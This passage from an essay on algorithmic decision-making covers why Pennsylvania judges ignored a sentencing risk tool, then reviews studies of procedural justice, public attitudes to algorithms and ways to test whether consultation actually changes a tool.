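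The tool's rules support this explanation without relying on what judges say about themselves. Pruss reports that anyone under 21 receives 5 points for age, and a low-risk score must be below 5. A 19-year-old with no record and a minor charge therefore can't be scored as low-risk, despite being an obvious candidate for an alternative sentence. State court rules already require judges to give a reason if they go without a report on a defendant who is under 21, has no earlier offence or could be locked up for a year or more. The tool gives no advice about many of these defendants and repeats existing advice about others.

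However, a judge who has never noticed the recommendation can't have decided that it is useless, so perceived uselessness is not the whole explanation. The commission could test whether ignorance is the main problem by explaining the form to a random half of the state's judges and comparing how often each half orders reports. If the informed judges ordered no more reports than the others, ignorance would not be the main problem.

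### When ignoring a tool is right

Following the Pennsylvania tool could have hurt the people it was supposed to help, because some would have waited in jail for a pre-sentence report. The report can take 60 days or more, and low-risk people often face short sentences, so the wait could be longer than the punishment. One judge refused to give a defendant "8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so".

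This problem would affect many of the tool's recommendations. The low group contains 18% of offenders and the high group 4%, so about four in five recommendations concern low-risk people. One interviewee thought some judges might take the words on the form as a sign of danger, and those judges would usually be wrong. The reports also take staff time. The commission expected probation offices to do about 11% more assessments, and WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) reports a concern that these offices were already overworked.

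Ignoring a tool can also do harm, especially when people do it selectively. Pruss cites a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges disregarded recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities. In Virginia, however, following the tool strictly would have meant longer sentences for young people, and judges prevented some of this by departing from it. The Pennsylvania commission cites research showing that judges tend to overestimate risk and do better when they combine their judgement with data. Judges who never look at a score may therefore jail people who would have been safe to release.

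A high rate of use therefore doesn't prove that a tool works. Allegheny County's screeners were valuable partly because they often overrode scores that were wrong. To judge a sentencing tool, the commission would need to know whether it led to more alternative sentences, and whether the people who received them reoffended more or less than similar people who went to prison. Garrett and Monahan cite work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that Virginia's tool had no effect on reoffending, even though some judges used it.

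Pruss concludes that states should abandon such tools because they take a lot of money and effort and have shown no benefit. The evidence justifies dropping the tool Pruss studied, but it is weaker against tools that give judges information they have asked for. However, the judges in the study said that even the more detailed reports rarely changed a sentence.

Some opponents regard the unused tool as a success. Hannah Sassaman, a community organiser in Philadelphia, called the final version "considerably less damaging" than the earlier ones. But the tool still satisfies the 2010 law, so legislators may believe they have done something about unequal sentences and crowded prisons even though judges' decisions have not changed.

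## Whether a say in the process makes affected people accept it

A benefit applicant can't ignore a refusal the way a judge can ignore a sentencing tool, so for people subject to a decision, acceptance means regarding it as fair and being willing to abide by it. People sometimes accept a decision that goes against them because they think the decision-maker reached it fairly. Psychologists call the perceived fairness of the process procedural justice, to distinguish it from the fairness of the result.

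### Being heard and having influence

The psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker explained procedural justice in terms of control. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) builds on their work and distinguishes process control from outcome control. Process control is influence over the evidence and rules that a decision-maker uses, and outcome control is the ability to appeal or change the decision afterwards. At a bail hearing, an attorney who speaks for the arrested person gives them some process control, and an appeal offers them outcome control.

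Giving an opinion can make a process seem fairer to people even when it can't change the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students who had to meet a target on a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some gave it after hearing that the target was final, and some had no chance to speak. Those who spoke beforehand rated the process as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than did those who never spoke. Psychologists call this the voice effect. It suggests that people value influence, and also value being heard for other reasons, such as the respect it shows them.

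The voice effect is a reason to keep acceptance separate from legitimacy. Acceptance is an attitude, which researchers can measure with a survey. A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it, for example because the law allows it, the evidence supports it and those affected had a fair chance to object. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may see a process as unfair even if it meets an objective standard of fairness. People may also see an unfair process as fair, and so accept a decision they should have challenged. Researchers often use "legitimacy" for the attitude, so a study that reports higher legitimacy may have measured only participants' attitudes.

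### Dividing food with an algorithm

Lee and colleagues tested the effects of explaining an algorithm's decision and letting people change it (outcome control) with 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group had food and drink to share, worth $1 to $5 an item, which the participants kept. Each person entered how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm from the website Spliddit divided the items. The researchers then explained the algorithm and showed everyone's preferences and results in a table. Afterward, participants tried out other divisions, discussed them as a group and could change the result.

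After each stage, participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table's overall averages combine the study's separate figures for participants who were satisfied at first and those who were less satisfied.

| What participants rated | After the algorithm's division | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, all 71 participants | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Own share, the 44 who first found it fair | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
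| Own share, the 27 who first found it less fair | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| The whole group's division, all 71 participants | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Explanation made little difference on average because it raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Some people had felt sorry for another person over an item that person received, then learned that the person had wanted it. Others had been happy with their share until they saw that someone else's was worth much more. The opposite changes in the second and third rows may be partly due to chance, since people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. The averages for all participants do not have this problem, and they rose clearly only after people could change the division.

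Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the division. In the others, people still came to see the result as fair, often because they had looked for a better division and found none. They also learned reasons from the discussion that the numbers had left out. One participant was happy for someone else to have an item after learning that the person wanted it for a flight.

Unlike people given the late hearing in the 1990 experiment, the groups that changed nothing had the power to make changes. All groups went through the stages in the same order, and none held a discussion without that power, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from control and how much from discussion.

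The algorithm's scores also limited people's control. Eleven participants found it hard to go against them. In one group, a person wanted to give their only item to someone who valued it more, and the other person agreed. A third participant pointed out how far the giver's score would fall, and the group kept the division as it was.

The explanation also led twelve participants to blame unsatisfactory results on the preferences people had entered, which an organisation might find convenient. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." That may be reasonable when friends divide snacks, but a benefit applicant who filled in a confusing form could also blame themselves for a wrongful refusal and decide not to appeal.

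### What the public would give up for involvement

Most people will never help design a public algorithm, so their acceptance may depend on whether they care that someone else did. König and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, surveyed more than 3,000 people in Germany in two studies. Participants made ten choices, each between two versions of an algorithm and no algorithm. In the first study, the algorithm predicted burglaries for the police. The second study added one that predicted skin cancer.

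The versions differed in four ways. Stakeholders had no involvement, gave their opinion, or their consent was required. Only the software company had insight into how the tool worked, the organisation using it did too, or independent experts tested it thoroughly. The tool correctly predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries, or 85, 90 or 95 for some participants in the second study. It cost each household 6, 12 or 18 euros a year.

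Stakeholder involvement made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but the algorithm's effectiveness mattered much more. In the first study, people preferred a tool that predicted 10 of every 100 burglaries to having no tool, even without transparency or stakeholder involvement. Whether stakeholders gave their consent or only their opinion made no clear difference to people's choices, although consent would give stakeholders far more power.

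König and colleagues conclude that citizens would give up transparency and involvement for small gains in effectiveness, but whether those gains are small is debatable. In the first study, participants valued letting the organisation see how the tool worked as much as a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in effectiveness. For a tool that predicts 5 of every 100 burglaries, that gain would nearly double its success. Participants who saw the higher effectiveness rates valued transparency as much as a gain of more than six points. If a skin cancer tool improved from detecting 85 of every 100 cancers to detecting 91, it would miss nine instead of 15. People who would forgo that improvement for transparency seem to care a good deal about transparency. In the second study, however, participants valued involvement less than transparency.

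The choices also left out false alarms. A police algorithm can predict more burglaries by flagging more streets, which may lead officers to stop more innocent people. Participants saw only the share of burglaries the algorithm predicted, so they could not weigh this harm. Someone who expects the police to stop them might value involvement more than the average member of the public does.

Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski report in *Why it's not just about the outcome* that democratic participation and transparency matter to citizens independently of the resulting policy. König and colleagues cite the same three researchers for the finding that people care mainly about results. The two findings are compatible, since people can value participation for its own sake but care more about whether the policy works.

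### Accepting a lost vote

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a collective decision that went against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone voted on three proposals: setting a minimum wage of $30 an hour, considering race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and giving domestic job applicants priority over foreign ones.

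About half the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Separately, about half saw a display of other people's predicted support for each proposal. These participants had to open three profiles of people with different views, where they could read about each person's experiences and hear recordings of their voice. The four resulting groups, of 42 to 48 people each, had both the interview and the display, only the interview, only the display, or neither.

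The researchers fixed the result in advance so that every participant lost every vote. They selected the profiles to match, so each participant saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage.

The next table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.71 means that the average person who saw the display had more trust than about three-quarters of those who did not.

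| Measure | Effect of the display alone | Effect of the interview alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | No clear effect |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 (borderline) | No clear effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 (borderline) | 0.51 |

People who had the interview felt more heard but did not clearly trust the decision more. One said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard." The interview also seems to have weakened the display's effect. Among those interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. An organisation that spends a lot of time collecting people's views could therefore disappoint them more when it does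 not act on those views.

The interview result is less certain than the display result. The interviewed participants had agreed to a long conversation and came back a week later, while the others were new recruits, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It is also unclear which part of the display built trust, since the recordings may have helped, but some participants mainly liked seeing how others had voted.

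The result is worrying in one respect, because the display increased trust in decisions that no participant could have influenced. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were fake but was reassured by hearing their own recording. The recordings were genuine, but the crowd in the display was a biased selection. A government could use the same technique to make an unpopular decision look like the will of the majority.

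### What people choose when they set the standard

Asking people whether a process feels fair shows little about what they would change. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI expertise to do a task that experts usually do. The participants examined a model that used 20 facts about each loan applicant to classify them as a good or bad credit risk. They decided which groups the model should not disadvantage, how to measure fairness for each group and how much unfairness to tolerate. Each session took nearly two hours, and the researchers analysed the choices of 26 people.

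| Question | Common expert practice | What participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts should the fairness check cover? | Age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker | Six facts on average, including whether the applicant gave a phone number and how many dependents they had |
| How should one measure fairness? | One measure for everything, often equal approval rates between groups | 20 of 26 people used different measures for different facts, and nobody chose equal approval rates |
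| How much unfairness is acceptable? | A gap of 10% or even 20% | Often 3% to 6% |

The most popular measure was counterfactual fairness, under which the result must stay the same if only one fact about the applicant changes, so a 24-year-old should get the same rating as an otherwise identical 50-year-old. For foreign workers, participants most often wanted the model to approve creditworthy applicants at the same rate as it did for locals, and to wrongly approve other applicants at the same rate too. The average gap they would accept was 3.2 percentage points. If the model approved 80% of creditworthy local applicants, it would have to approve at least 76.8% of creditworthy foreign workers. A 10-point gap would allow 70%.

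These standards would be hard to meet together, because making a model fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another. The participants knew this, but they did not have to build a model that met their demands or decide how many good loans a bank should give up to meet them. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities during the session, and nine found it hard work to understand the measures. A short survey would have recorded their first answers, which might have been quite different.

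Luo and colleagues excluded the answers of four other participants because the study was about fairness of results. These participants thought fairness depended on whether the bank judged people by their ability to repay, not on differences in results between groups. Excluding them makes sense for the analysis, but a bank that did the same would be ignoring people who disagreed with how it framed the question.

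The study did not test whether setting the standard made people more willing to accept a refusal, but it does show that people may ask for more than an expert would have offered. If a bank consults its customers, keeps a 10% limit and finds that they now trust the model more, those customers may have accepted a standard they would have rejected if they had understood it.

### Few participants had much to lose

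None of these experiments involved people who depended on the decision-maker for something important.

| Study | What participants did | Could they change the result? | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley | Gave an opinion on a target | Only if they spoke before it was set | An easier task |
| Lee and colleagues | Adjusted a division of food | Yes | A snack or drink |
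| König and colleagues | Compared imaginary algorithms | No | Nothing |
| Fulay and colleagues | Voted, and in some cases gave an interview | No | A vote with no real effect |
| Luo and colleagues | Set standards for a loan model | No | Nothing |

It is hard to predict how the results would change with more at stake. A person who loses their income may care much less about a polite hearing than someone who loses a chocolate bar. People also tend to judge an AI system fairer when it gives them a good result, which is why Luo and colleagues did not tell participants how the model would rate them. But respect may matter more to someone whom officials have treated as a suspect for years.

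Dependent people are also harder to survey. A benefit recipient who is afraid of losing the benefit may tell the welfare office that its process is fair. An independent researcher could get more honest answers, especially by asking recipients after their cases have closed and not giving the office their names.

### Consent that a hearing may not deserve

The strongest reason for caution is that letting people speak without giving them any power may win their consent when it is not warranted. If people feel better about a decision after speaking, an organisation can gain their acceptance without improving the decision, which is cheaper than correcting a faulty tool. This effect is the psychological basis for what critics call participation washing.

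The harm can be practical. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful refusals, appeals corrected about 86. Suppose staff phone each person and listen kindly but change nothing, and the appeal rate falls from 12% to 8%. Appeals would then correct only about 58. A survey might show that the calls made the process seem fairer, even though about 28 more people would lose something they were entitled to.

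Defenders of such hearings reply that being heard has value in itself. Lee and colleagues point to research in which people see a chance to speak as a sign that the decision-maker recognises their status and cares about them. A family may want a doctor to hear what a dying relative was like even if no treatment is left to choose, and that conversation seems worthwhile even though it can't change the outcome. The ratings from students in the 1990 experiment who spoke too late to affect the decision support this reply.

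If a hearing makes people more willing to accept a decision, that is a good reason to hold one, but it doesn't justify the decision. A welfare office that has wrongly refused someone still owes them the money, however respectfully it listens. The office should also say beforehand what the hearing can change. Applicants who know that the caseworker can't reverse a refusal can file an appeal as well as talk to the caseworker, but those who mistake the conversation for an appeal may miss the deadline.

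When a decision is sound, it is better for people to understand and accept it than to spend months fighting it. But an organisation needs evidence other than their acceptance to know that the decision is sound.

### Testing for influence

Organisations can check directly whether participation had any influence. Hess and Geissel (2016), in *Between ‘deepening democracy’ and ‘window-dressing’*, assume that public dialogue can either affect policy or serve as decoration, so they study its effects on policy. For an AI tool, the organisation would record each group's requests, its own responses and any changes it made. It could then run the old and new versions of the tool on the same past cases. The table shows an invented record for a city that consults claimants about a tool for screening benefit applications.

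| What claimants asked for | The city's answer | Recommendations that changed in 1,000 past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Larger print in letters | Accepted | 0 |
| Stop counting old debts as a warning sign | Accepted | 30 |
| A phone call before every refusal | Refused because of the cost | 0 |
| No screening tool | No answer | 0 |

The city could truthfully announce that it had accepted half the requests. But the record shows that only one of the accepted requests changed the tool's recommendations, in 3% of cases, and that the city never answered the most important request. Amsterdam did much the same with Smart Check when it changed the variables but kept the tool. Counting changed recommendations has limits too, because a phone call could prevent many wrongful refusals without changing any recommendation, and the only way to find out is to try the calls.

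A change that follows a request may have another cause, such as an earlier objection from the city's lawyers to counting old debts. To check this, officials could publish a dated version of their plan before the first meeting, along with any changes they already expect to make. A city with many local offices could also consult claimants at only a randomly chosen half of them, then compare how much the rules changed in each half. Someone outside the city government should keep the record, and claimants should be able to correct it if it omits or softens what they said.

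The city could also measure acceptance twice, before and after participants see the record. If their trust falls sharply when they learn what happened to their requests, it depended on a false belief about their influence. If it stays about the same, they may have valued the hearing itself or found the city's reasons convincing. Researchers could do the same in an experiment like the one with 181 people by telling participants that the result was fixed in advance and then asking again how much they trust it.
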